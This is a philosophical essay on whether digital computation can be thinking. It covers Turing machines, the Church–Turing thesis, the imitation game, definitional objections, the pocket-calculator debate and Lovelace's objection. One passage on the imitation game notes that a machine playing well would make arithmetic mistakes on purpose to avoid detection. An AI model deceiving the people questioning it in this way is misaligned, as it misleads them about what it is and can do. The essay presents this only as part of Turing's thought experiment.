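# Can digital computation be thinking? The arguments from definition, learning, Gödel's theorems, free will and understanding

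## What the question asks

Whether a digital computer could think is a question in the philosophy of mind. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave it its best-known form in 1950, when few such computers existed, by asking "Can machines think?" People who answer no give different reasons. Some hold that a machine does only what its programmers told it to do. Others appeal to a theorem about the limits of formal proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Others argue that thinking requires free will, or that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding them. And some think no such argument is needed, because anyone who knows what "computing" and "thinking" mean can tell that computing is not thinking.

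To judge these answers one has to know what computing is, and the standard account of that is also Turing's.

### Computation and the Turing machine

Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols or states according to fixed rules. Long division on paper is an example. In the 1930s "computer" was a job title, and thousands of people did such work by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments. Turing (1936) set out to analyse their work in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. In the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem", logicians wanted a mechanical method for telling whether any given formula is provable. To show that there is none, Turing first had to say what a mechanical method is.

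His answer was an abstract device, now known as a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of instructions specifies, for each state and symbol, what to write on the square, which way to move, and which state to enter next.

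Here is a Turing machine that adds. Numbers are rows of strokes, so the sum 2 + 1 appears on the tape as `1 1 + 1`. The head starts on the leftmost stroke, in state A.

| State | Symbol read | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | blank | move right, enter state B |
| B | 1 | 1 | move right, stay in state B |
| B | + | 1 | stop |

The head reads the first stroke, erases it, moves right and enters state B. It reads the second stroke, leaves it alone and moves right again. Then it reads the plus sign, writes a stroke over it and stops. With an underscore for the blank, the tape has gone from `1 1 + 1` to `_ 1 + 1` to `_ 1 1 1`. Three strokes are left, the right answer. The same three lines of the table will add any two positive whole numbers, because the machine always erases one stroke and writes one where the plus sign stood. The table contains no mention of numbers or adding, a fact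 that critics of machine thinking have strongly emphasized.

### Universality

Adding and multiplying take different tables of instructions, but Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any such table. A table is a finite string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. The universal machine has a fixed table of its own, which makes it repeatedly look up the line of the other machine's table that fits the present state and symbol, and carry that line out. It adds if its tape holds the adding table in code, followed by `1 1 + 1`, and does something else if given a different table. In modern terms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains, the table is a program, the universal machine is the computer that runs it, and programs are data that other programs can handle.

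Real computers fall short of the ideal because their memories are finite. But in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, which is a machine that jumps from one definite state to another, like a wheel that clicks round. The computer then working at Manchester already had about 10^50,000 possible states. A universal computer can also be made of anything that carries out the same operations. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that he never completed, would have been one even though it ran on wheels and cards. Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and computers is only a superficial similarity.

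### The Church–Turing thesis, and what it leaves open about brains

The usual view of what Turing machines can do is the Church–Turing thesis: a Turing machine can calculate anything that a mechanical method can. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put the thesis forward independently. "Mechanical" is a technical term here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a mechanical, or "effective", method as a finite number of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person can in principle carry out the method with only paper and pencil, and needs no insight or ingenuity to do so.

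The thesis is well supported. Church's definition of calculability looked nothing like Turing's, yet both picked out exactly the same mathematical functions, and there are no known counterexamples. Most logicians accept the thesis, though few would say that anyone has proved it. Turing described the status of a close relative of the thesis as "something between a theorem and a definition". The thesis also implies that rote methods have the same limits as Turing machines. For example, no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually stop when given its description. If the thesis is right, a clerk following a rulebook can't do this either.

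The Church–Turing thesis does not imply that some Turing machine can do whatever a brain does. People who draw this conclusion reason that the brain is a mechanism and that Turing machines can do anything mechanical, but they use "mechanical" in two senses. In the thesis it means "by rote, as a clerk would do it". Applied to the brain, it means "by physical causes", and the thesis does not cover what physical causes can bring about. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, calls this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy, a name he takes from the philosopher Jack Copeland. The mistake is common on both sides of the debate. The philosopher John Searle, the best-known opponent of the idea that running a program could amount to understanding, thought it followed from Church's thesis that a computer could simulate the brain.

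The inference instead requires a claim about physics, that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open question. Physical quantities seem to vary continuously, whereas a Turing machine works with discrete symbols. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a system obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that contradicts the claim, although nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. Genuine randomness, if nature contains any, may be another exception.

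Piccinini also objects that the physical claim, even if true, would apply to the weather and stomachs as much as to brains, so it could not explain what is special about thinking. I think this objection is the more important one for the present question. A narrower claim, that every physical device that computes can compute only what a Turing machine can, is more plausible, but it applies to the brain only if the brain computes, which is what had to be shown. Whether brains compute is therefore an empirical question. But a gap in one argument for computable brains is not evidence that brains are uncomputable, and Piccinini sees little reason to believe that neurons have access to the exotic physics that a device more powerful than a Turing machine would need.

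### Three questions and an argument

"Can computers think?" combines three questions: Do present computers think? Could some possible digital computer think, whether or not anyone ever builds it? Is all thinking, including ours, computation? Turing asked about "imaginable computers" rather than existing ones, so showing that a particular chatbot does not think does not answer his question.

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation. It does not imply that all computation is thinking, so a pocket calculator that computes without thinking is not a counterexample. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* goes further and treats the claim that all thought is computation as logically independent of the claim that some artificial computation is thought. People might think without computing while a machine thinks by computing, or all thinking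 might be computation while no artificial computation is thinking.

That last possibility bears on the basic argument for thinking machines, which is short:

1. Thinking is some kind of computation.
2. A universal machine, with the right program, can perform any computation.
3. So a digital computer, with the right program, can think.

This argument works only if "is" in the opening line means that anything carrying out a certain computation is thereby thinking. If thinking is computation *plus something else*, the argument fails, as it would for banknotes. Every banknote is a printed pattern, and a good enough press can print any pattern, but a forger's copy is not a banknote, because a banknote also needs the right issuer. Turing (1951) offered a conditional version in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio. He said that if any machine deserves the description "brain", then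 any digital computer can come to deserve it too.

Most objections are to the claim that thinking is computation. According to the definitional objection, the meanings of the words already rule this out. Two other objections are that thinking requires the ability to originate something, or free will, which rule-governed machines supposedly lack. Arguments from Gödel's theorem are meant to show that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no Turing machine could establish. If they succeed, at least some human thinking is not computation. Searle objects to the strong reading. He accepts that a computer could simulate a brain, but denies that running the program would be enough for the machine to have thoughts about anything.

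The claim about universal machines is disputed less, since its mathematical core is a theorem. But the claim is that machines *perform* computations, and some philosophers doubt that a machine computes anything except as its users interpret it. Another objection, which disputes neither premise, is that no feasible amount of learning from data could ever find the right program. This would be a problem for engineers, but it would not show that the program does not exist.

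### The imitation game

Turing replaced his question with another instead of defining "thinking". He described a game with three players: a man, a woman, and an interrogator in a separate room who questions both by teleprinter and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in his paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the version people now call the Turing test, a machine simply competes against a human being.

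The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The respondent takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. A machine playing the game well would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the interrogators at the Loebner Prize competition in 2000 identified the machines every time. That result predates large language models, the neural networks behind present-day chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

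What Turing wrote fits badly with the common reading that he defined thinking as success in the game. He raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and so fail the game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does turn out to play well. So a machine that fails may still be thinking. He also said that the original question could not be dropped altogether, because people would disagree about whether the new one was a fair replacement.

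Passing is better understood as evidence, and its strength depends on what else could have produced the pass. Turing likened the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. A machine that only played a recording of someone reading a sonnet couldn't say whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, or why "a winter's day" wouldn't. Each good answer makes a simple explanation, such as a recording, less likely. But a candidate who doesn't understand can still pass if the trick is good enough, and the rules of the game don't exclude a trick that nobody has thought of.

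### Output, procedure and material

This suggests asking about a machine at more than one level: the outputs it gives for its inputs, the procedure that produces them, and the material that carries out the procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a distinction of this kind, and Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) use it in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* to sort objections to conscious machines. Consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the machine, differs from thinking, but objections to either can be sorted this way.

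Their example is sorting a list. One program, bubble sort, repeatedly goes through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Another, merge sort, cuts the list into pieces, sorts them and merges them. The two programs produce the same output by different procedures. When bubble sort runs on computers from two manufacturers, the procedure is the same but the hardware differs.

The distinction shows an ambiguity in the claim that a universal machine can perform any computation. Turing and Church established that the universal machine can produce the same results as any Turing machine, but it may reach them by different steps. A universal Turing machine takes one step at a time, so it cannot carry out the steps of a system whose parts all change at once, though it can calculate what that system will do. Anyone who believes that thinking depends on *how* a system reaches its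 answers therefore needs more than matching answers to conclude that a computer thinks.

Turing's treatment of the nervous system shows the same thing. He granted that it is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", since a tiny difference in the size of a nerve impulse may have large effects. He replied with the example of a different continuous device, an analogue calculating machine. If asked for π, this machine would give a number close to 3.14, with a small error. A digital computer could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would hardly be able to tell the two machines apart. This is convincing as a claim about output, but it does nothing to persuade someone who thinks that the continuous process itself matters.

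Objections to thinking machines can concern a machine's outputs, its procedure or its physical material. A Gödelian argues that a human mathematician can produce outputs that a program cannot. Someone who complains that a chatbot only repeats patterns from its training text is objecting to its procedure, and a better program might satisfy them. No program will satisfy a person who holds that only living tissue can think. Campero and colleagues add that objections also differ in force. One can deny that computational organisation produces a mind and still allow that some digital machine has one because of other features of its hardware. It is also possible to accept that minds are computational but deny that digital machines can have them, on the grounds that the computation has to be analogue.

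Neural networks make the level of procedure harder to think about, because nobody writes their procedure down in the ordinary way. In a hand-written program, a person has chosen every rule. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Programmers write the rules for this arithmetic and for adjusting the weights in response to examples, but the weights come from training, and the programmers may have little idea why they work. A network running on an ordinary computer is still digital computation, because every multiplication and adjustment follows a fixed rule, and a clerk with enough paper and an enormous amount of time could carry them all out. As Piccinini notes, the networks that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 were less powerful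 than Turing machines without a tape and exactly as powerful with one. Turing, who proposed educating a machine like a child, saw that people would find it paradoxical for a rule-governed machine to learn, since learning seems to change the rules. He answered that learning changes only the lesser rules, not the rules that govern how they change, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States.

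## Can a definition show that computers do not think?

Someone who thinks that the meaning of "think" settles the matter needs to know nothing about universal machines or neural networks. The whole argument takes three lines:

1. By the meaning of the word, only a living creature can think.
2. A digital computer is not a living creature.
3. So no digital computer can think.

Other versions of the argument replace "living creature" with "conscious being" or "human being". If the first premise is true by definition, as "only an unmarried man can be a bachelor" is, better hardware will not enable a computer to think. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, observes that the best-known version, by the American philosopher Paul Ziff, doesn't depend on any assumption about technology. Technical progress since the 1950s has therefore not answered it.

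### From the dictionary to the living animal

The crudest version of the argument relies on a dictionary. In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), Mays, a colleague of Turing's at the University of Manchester, looked up "machine" in the Oxford English Dictionary, which described a machine as something whose parts move mechanically and contrasted it with "a being having life, consciousness and will". If that is what the word means, "machines can think" sounds wrong for the same reason as "bachelors can have wives". Mays admitted that this was in a sense "a puzzle of our own making". He said that a device that could do everything people do would not be what we now mean by a machine, and that we might call it a robot instead, just as we would find a new name for a vehicle halfway between a car and a motorcycle. That concession undermines the argument, because renaming the device doesn't change what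 it can do. Turing was also asking specifically about digital computers, which he defined by how they work, and nothing in his description of them excludes life or consciousness.

Ludwig Wittgenstein treats the question more carefully in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, sections 359–360). He asks whether the claim that a machine surely cannot think is an empirical statement, and answers that it isn't. We say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. Someone who rejects thinking machines is therefore showing how the word is used, rather than reporting an observation, as a zoologist might in saying that no living bird has teeth. Wittgenstein adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits. Earlier in the book he explains the likeness in terms of behaviour, writing that only what behaves like a living human being can be said to see or be conscious. By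 that standard, a pocket calculator could not be said to think, but a robot that behaved enough like a person might be.

Ziff tried to exclude the robot as well. In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959) he argued that robots are mechanisms and not organisms, that there could be a broken-down robot but not a dead one, and that only living creatures can literally have feelings. This argument applies to thinking only if a thing that cannot feel cannot think. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) reports a fuller argument that Ziff made to him in conversation. Suppose something grows in your garden and looks just like a flower, but when you take it apart you find gears, vacuum tubes and miniature furnaces. You would call it a clever mechanism and not an unusual plant. Ziff concluded that structure, not behaviour, decides whether a thing is alive. Since he held that only living things can be conscious, he also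 concluded that a robot built of mechanisms is not conscious, whatever it does.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed Wittgenstein's remark furthest, in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They hold that words such as "think", "believe" and "decide" apply to a whole living animal on the basis of what it does. Even saying that a brain thinks is a mistake on their view, like saying that an aeroplane's engine flies. This is the strongest version of the argument because it has a reason behind it as well as a dictionary entry. We recognise thought in creatures that want things, pursue them, hesitate and change course. If something wants nothing and has no life to lead, it is unclear what saying that it thinks would add to a description of how it works.

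### What kind of definition?

How much a definition can prove depends on what kind it is. Some definitions are stipulations, in which someone decides how to use a word. For example, someone might decide that "thinking" will mean "thinking done by living tissue". That decision can't be false, but it gives no information about computers. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) describes a robot that talks sensibly but has no sensations. We could decide to say that only things with feelings "mean what they say", but that wouldn't settle what gives words their meanings. According to the essay, words get their meanings from their place in a highly complex network that relates them to things.

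A definition can also be a report of how people use a word. Turing rejected this approach on his first page because it would let a Gallup poll settle whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He predicted that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Mays answered that there would be no problem to discuss if only the English of A.D. 2000 mattered, and that what mattered was how people used the words in his own day. He had no means of taking a poll, so he went to the dictionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that Turing's forecast has come true in one sense, since even people who would deny outright that machines think find it hard to avoid saying that missiles seek heat or that a computer is trying to initialise its printer.

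These facts do not help either side much. How people talk depends partly on what they already believe, so it is not independent evidence for those beliefs. When "computer" was a job title, a dictionary definition would have seemed to prove that no machine could be a computer. Likewise, if everyone says that chatbots think, that is not evidence that they do, just as whales would still breathe air if everyone started to call them fish.

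Finally, a definition can be a theory of what a thing is. People recognised gold by its colour, softness and weight long before anyone knew that a gold atom has 79 protons. Yet having 79 protons is what makes something gold, so iron pyrites, or fool's gold, isn't gold, however much it looks like gold. An opponent of thinking machines can say that computers are like fool's gold because they appear to think but lack the nature of thinking things. This is a serious position, but it took chemistry to show what pyrites is, and a dictionary can't show that computers don't think. The opponent has to say what the nature of thinking is and show that computers lack it.

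Mays made a similar demand of the behaviourists, who wanted to define mental states as patterns of behaviour. He said physicists could identify middle C with a vibration of 256 cycles per second only because people could already recognise the note by ear and measure the vibration separately, and had found that the two went together. Nobody had established so exact a correlation for anger or pain. Mays said the same of brain states, and the objection applies equally to anyone who wants to define thinking by the tissue that does it.

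### Banning the word

David Chalmers proposed a test for such disagreements in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). The parties stop using the contested word and see whether they still disagree about anything. In an old example from William James, a squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the word "round", we can say that he has been to the north, east, south and west of it, and that he has never been behind it. Everyone agrees with both statements, so the dispute was only about a word. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that the disagreement can't be stated without them. A dispute over such a word can be real even if the test finds no remaining disagreement.

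Mays more or less shows what remains of the argument if we ban the word "think". After about three pages of definitions, he turns to what he believes the machine lacks, and each of his claims can be accepted or rejected without defining the word. He first argues that if the machine told us it had toothache, we would suspect a gramophone record inside, because we don't credit it with private experience. He also objects to its method. The logic machines of his day worked through every combination of the premises, eliminated the inconsistent ones and displayed the answer, all without insight, and he argues that a man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page has not exercised judgement either. His third claim is that the machine's symbols are "a meaningless array of marks" until someone interprets them. Lastly, he quotes the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, who said that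 the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand.

The same thing happens when other people give up the word:

| What someone may say instead of "it can't think" | What the dispute is then about |
|---|---|
| It only gives back what programmers or training data put in | Learning and originality |
| It can't recognise truths that its own rules can't prove | Gödel's theorems |
| It has no choice about what it does | Free will |
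| Its symbols mean nothing to it | Understanding |
| There is nothing it is like to be it | Consciousness |

Any of these claims may be true, but someone who relies on one has to show both that computers lack the property and that thinking requires it, and the definition shows neither. If we define thinking to include free will, for example, we still have to ask whether human beings have free will, and whether we would stop calling them thinkers if they did not.

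### The pocket calculator

Ordinary usage can also give the opposite answer. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, calls his calculator Cal and offers this argument:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people accept the premises, at least in the way they talk, and reject the conclusion. They usually reply that "calculates" means one thing when said of a person and another when said of Cal. The argument would then be like "Banks lend money; the Thames has banks; so the Thames has something that lends money." If so, we should be able to say what Cal's so-called calculating lacks. Hauser considers four traditional marks of the mental: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality (being about something) and unity. To each he applies the rule that a criterion of thinking is unacceptable if it implies that people don't think, or that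 we can't tell whether they do in cases where we believe we know well enough. Applying a criterion only to machines would assume what has to be proved.

Hauser thinks consciousness fails as a criterion for thinking because nobody can verify it in anyone else. Autonomy has the same problem if our evidence for it is an inner feeling of freedom, and without that evidence he doesn't see how we could establish autonomy even in ourselves.

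The rule is right that nobody should demand of Cal what they would never demand of their neighbour, but the part about verification confuses what thinking is with how we detect it. Gold had 79 protons before anyone could count them. Likewise, consciousness could be necessary for thought even though we normally judge by behaviour. Mays had already given much the same answer to Turing, who argued that anyone who insists on consciousness must accept that he can know only his own mind. Mays replied that being directly aware of our own mental states does not prevent us from knowing about other people's indirectly.

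Intentionality is harder to dismiss. Searle's form of the objection is that a computer's symbols mean something only to its users. Hauser prefers a version by the philosopher Fred Dretske because it specifies something observable that is missing. A computer may store the line `animal(X) :- dog(X)`, which in the programming language Prolog represents the fact that dogs are animals. The sight or sound of a dog can bring the word "dog" to your mind, but the stored symbol has no such connection to dogs. Hauser replies that a person blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and mean *red* by it, and that it would be absurd to say that most of the words in Helen Keller's books meant nothing to their deaf and blind author. Nobody has seen or heard the number two, either. The most we could require is an ability to use the numeral in counting, and Hauser thinks that counting key presses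 would be enough for Cal.

The computer scientist William Rapaport answered this at a conference in 1991, and *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) records the exchange. Rapaport says that Cal, being only a pocket calculator, can't count key presses, but that it does connect its buttons and display to internal states that play the part of numbers. He also points out that Keller had some causal contact with the world, through touch. Her case therefore shows that a thinker can do without sight and hearing, but not that it can do without all causal contact with the world.

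Unity is the idea that calculating counts as thinking only when it comes with enough other mental abilities. Hauser imagines a laptop, Sparky, that runs exactly Cal's procedure but can also do other things. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can do more. Anyone who demands unity has to explain which other abilities are necessary, how many, and why. Hauser adds that Cal's procedure only needs to be one he could carry out by hand, since he would be calculating if he did.

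That last step doesn't work. Someone could follow the three-line table for adding strokes with no idea that it has anything to do with numbers, and it is no easier to say whether that person is calculating than it is in Cal's case.

Rapaport mainly replies that "thinking" has a range of senses. In a minimal sense, to think is to exhibit at least one mental ability, so Cal does think, though this is unsurprising. In a maximal sense, to think is to exhibit all or most mental abilities, roughly what it would take to pass the Turing test, and calculating alone is not enough. Rapaport also notes that "calculating is thinking" could mean either that doing arithmetic is a kind of thinking or that computing is. He rejects the second claim, which even computationalists don't hold.

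Rapaport sees degrees between the extremes. He tests how far down they go by considering a calculator that can only add, one that can only add 2 and 3, and a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, a joke calculator that he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He suspects that we cross a boundary when we go from a physical device that runs a program to a mere text.

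Hauser denies that the word "think" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. If thinking in the full sense requires passing the Turing test, his cat doesn't think either, although she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. He seems to be right that a difference in degree is not a difference in meaning. But both sides agree that Cal does arithmetic, and Hauser doesn't claim that Cal is a conscious or unified self, so by Chalmers's test they have little left to argue about without the word "think". Their disagreement with Searle and Dretske would remain without the words "think" and "calculate", because, as Hauser reports them, Searle and Dretske deny that Cal really adds at all, on the grounds that its numerals are not about numbers.

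### "It is just computation"

People who deny that large language models think now rarely quote a dictionary, and more often say that the models are *just* computation, or just predict the next word. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "Just an X" fallacy. They argue that models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, and refuse to start from the low-level details of how the models compute. Those details don't settle on their own whether a model thinks, because a true description at one level need not exclude a true description at another. For example, describing a brain as a mass of cells exchanging ions doesn't show that people don't think.

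Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel for prediction, arguing that at the level where a language model is a predictor of the next word fragment, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sensory data. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call the habit of dismissing models as "just" predictors "Justaism" and object that critics don't specify or substantiate the capacities that the models supposedly lack.

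Sometimes, though, "just" is a good argument. Saying "it's just a recording" about a machine that recites a sonnet explains the whole performance and predicts where it will fail. To be as good, "it just predicts the next word" would need evidence that training for prediction produces the answers without any understanding, and some account of where the answers will fail. A critic who supplied this would be making a claim about the machine's procedure, and wouldn't need to use the word "thinking". Refuting the bad version of the argument also does little to show that language models think, which needs evidence of its own.

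Some critics name something specific that they say computers lack, such as embodiment, justification, or symbols grounded in the world. Cappelen and Dever call these arguments "Games of Lacks". They reply that the models do have the capacity or that thought doesn't require it, and they often support this by pointing out how much humans differ in their capacities. This is close to Hauser's rule and has the same weakness, because showing that thought doesn't require any one of these capacities doesn't show that it could occur without all of them. One person can think without sight and another without movement, but it doesn't follow that something could think with no senses, no body and no needs.

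Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness out of their argument, so they have no answer for someone who believes that thought requires consciousness. Their claim is also unusually broad. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that most people on either side of this debate argue about a particular mental capacity. Arguing about particular capacities is better because evidence that a model knows something, for example, may not be evidence that it wants anything.

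### Living creatures and brain processes

Some people will answer Chalmers's test by saying only that the computer lacks life. This doesn't seem to be a disguised claim about learning, Gödel's theorems, freedom or understanding. Is it more than a choice of words?

Putnam challenged Ziff's account with a thought experiment about a robot called Oscar. Oscar has the same psychology as a human being, not just similar behaviour. The best explanation of his behaviour uses the same psychological states, related in the same ways, as the best explanation of ours. Putnam imagined two such robots with the same design and programming, one made of hardware and the other of soft material like protoplasm. On Ziff's account, we may have to call the soft one living and conscious and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam, as a speaker of English, did not find that the word "alive" required him to say this. He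 explained the flower example by pointing out that plants hardly behave at all, so we naturally judge them by their structure. When something acts like an animal, the organisation of its behaviour counts for much more. The two criteria conflict in Oscar's case, which is why some people find it obvious that he is a machine and others that he is alive.

Putnam also argued that if "the robot is alive" were a contradiction, we could no more imagine a robot in love than a married bachelor. Yet readers of science fiction imagine such robots all the time. One of L. Frank Baum's Oz books, from 1907, has a clockwork man who, according to his label, thinks, speaks, acts and does everything but live, and children seem to follow the story. Imagination is weak evidence of what is possible, since people also enjoy stories about time travel, but it is better evidence about meanings, on which Ziff's argument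 depends. Wittgenstein had considered the point that in a fairy tale even a pot can see and hear, and answered that the pot can also talk, and so behaves like a person. That supports a link between thought and behaviour, but not one between thought and biology. Older usage doesn't support a link with biology either, since people have said for centuries that God and the angels think, without supposing that they have cells.

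The way we judge one another supports the same conclusion. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) discusses a humanlike machine called Harry. A child who knows no biology is about as justified as an adult in believing that other people have feelings. Our everyday evidence about other minds therefore doesn't depend on beliefs about what is inside them, and Harry provides the same kind of evidence. This is only initial evidence, and finding gears in Harry might overturn it, as it did with the flower. But anyone who says it should overturn the evidence needs to explain why gears matter.

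A defender of Ziff could argue that only something that has to keep itself alive has anything at stake, and that only a being with something at stake acts for purposes or means anything by its symbols. This may be true, but it isn't true by definition. It is largely a claim about purpose and understanding, and it leaves open whether a robot that had to maintain itself would qualify. Ziff's contrast between the broken-down and the dead does not settle that question. J. J. C. Smart, who replied to Ziff in the same year, pointed out that if the Genesis story were true, Adam and Eve would have been artefacts. Putnam makes the same point about design in general, arguing that if we discovered that superintelligent creators had built us and foreseen everything we say, we would not conclude that we had never been conscious.

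Bennett and Hacker can still object that Chalmers's test is unfair, because "think" belongs to a family of words that includes "want", "believe" and "notice", and anyone who objects to applying one of them to a computer will object to the rest. If we ban the whole family, we have no words left to say what computers lack. This may be a case of Chalmers's exception. But Bennett and Hacker also hold that we apply these words to a creature because of what it does. If so, what matters is how far a machine could come to act like a creature with a life of its own. Present computers may be nowhere near that, but this would not rule out later ones. If Bennett and Hacker insist that no behaviour would ever be enough, they need a reason beyond the way we now talk, because we developed that way of talking when only animals behaved like that.

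The appeal to the brain defines a sensation the way we define gold. If a sensation of red is a certain brain process, as gold is the element with 79 protons, a robot without a brain can't have one. Putnam showed that this conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant the identity for human beings. Call the human brain state P1 and the state that does the same job in the robot Oscar P2. We could identify the sensation with P1, which would exclude Oscar, or with "either P1 or P2", which would include him. The discovery that P1 occurs whenever people see red is consistent with both. With gold, the number of protons explains the colour, the weight and the chemical behaviour, so we know to define it by that number. To make the same case for neurons, someone would have to show that their chemistry, and not just their organisation, accounts for thought. Anyone who presses the definitional objection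 in this way is therefore making a factual claim about physical material, which can't be reduced to a claim about learning, Gödel's theorems, free will or understanding.

Putnam concluded, more radically, that whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He imagined Oscar's fellow robots building robots of their own and wondering whether those were conscious. He thought we can see that they would have no hidden fact left to discover, and that we are in the same position about Oscar. In his view, we must decide whether to treat Oscar as a member of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to call Oscar conscious, since discriminating against hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

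In a comment on the paper at the same symposium, Rogers Albritton objected that Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote", though he admitted that in an actual case we might helplessly accept such a robot. Anyone who believes there is a fact about whether Oscar feels anything will also reject the idea that we could settle it by deciding. And even if Putnam is right that the question is one of words, he is right only about a machine that already shares our whole psychology. We cannot settle by decision whether any program could produce such a machine.

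## Can a program originate anything?

Many people doubt that any program could produce such a machine, because they believe a program only gives back what someone put into it. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, made the classic statement of this view in the long notes she added to her translation of an article on Babbage's Analytical Engine. The notes appeared in London in 1843, in the third volume of *Scientific Memoirs*, according to the University of Oklahoma's catalogue, although Turing dated them to 1842. In Note G she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis, but it could not anticipate new truths.

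Later writers turned the remark into an argument about digital computers in general:

1. Anything that thinks can originate something.
2. A digital computer cannot originate anything.
3. So no digital computer can think.

Lovelace was describing one machine, and the passage isn't about thinking. The first premise, that thinking requires originating something, is also doubtful if originating demands much. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill is thinking but originates nothing. Turing compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. If thinking required the ability to produce whole theories, most people would not be thinkers.

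The second premise depends on what "originate" means, and people who quote Lovelace may have any of these claims in mind:

- A machine does only what its programmer foresaw.
- Its programmer deserves all the credit for whatever it produces.
- Its rules never change, so it can never get beyond them.

### Results that nobody foresaw

Lovelace's own examples refute the claim about foresight. Note G contains a program for the Bernoulli numbers, an endless sequence of fractions. She worked out that twenty-five operation cards would be enough to calculate all of them. Whoever prepared the cards would have foreseen the method but not the thousandth number. She also mentioned that different astronomers had published calculations of the moon's motion in which only 101 of about 295 coefficients agreed exactly. She expected the Engine to get rid of the errors that arose in computing them. Building it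 for this would be pointless if its operators already knew the answers. She also imagined people inventing formulas at random and getting results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she expected this to be little more than a philosophical amusement.

Turing answered the similar claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines surprised him very often, largely because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought the claim came from assuming that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it, a fallacy he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. People who assume this will see no merit in merely working out consequences.

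Turing expected critics to say that his surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when it comes from a person or a book. He was right, so the objection doesn't count against machines in particular. But surprise still isn't evidence of originality, since dice surprise people too. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Nobody would call that program creative, even though it was very hard to predict.

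### The child machine and a program with one weight

Turing also quoted Hartree, who thought that Lovelace's remark left room for a machine that could learn. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. If any discrete-state machine can originate something, the Engine could therefore have mimicked that machine, given enough speed and storage. Lovelace had no evidence that such a machine was possible.

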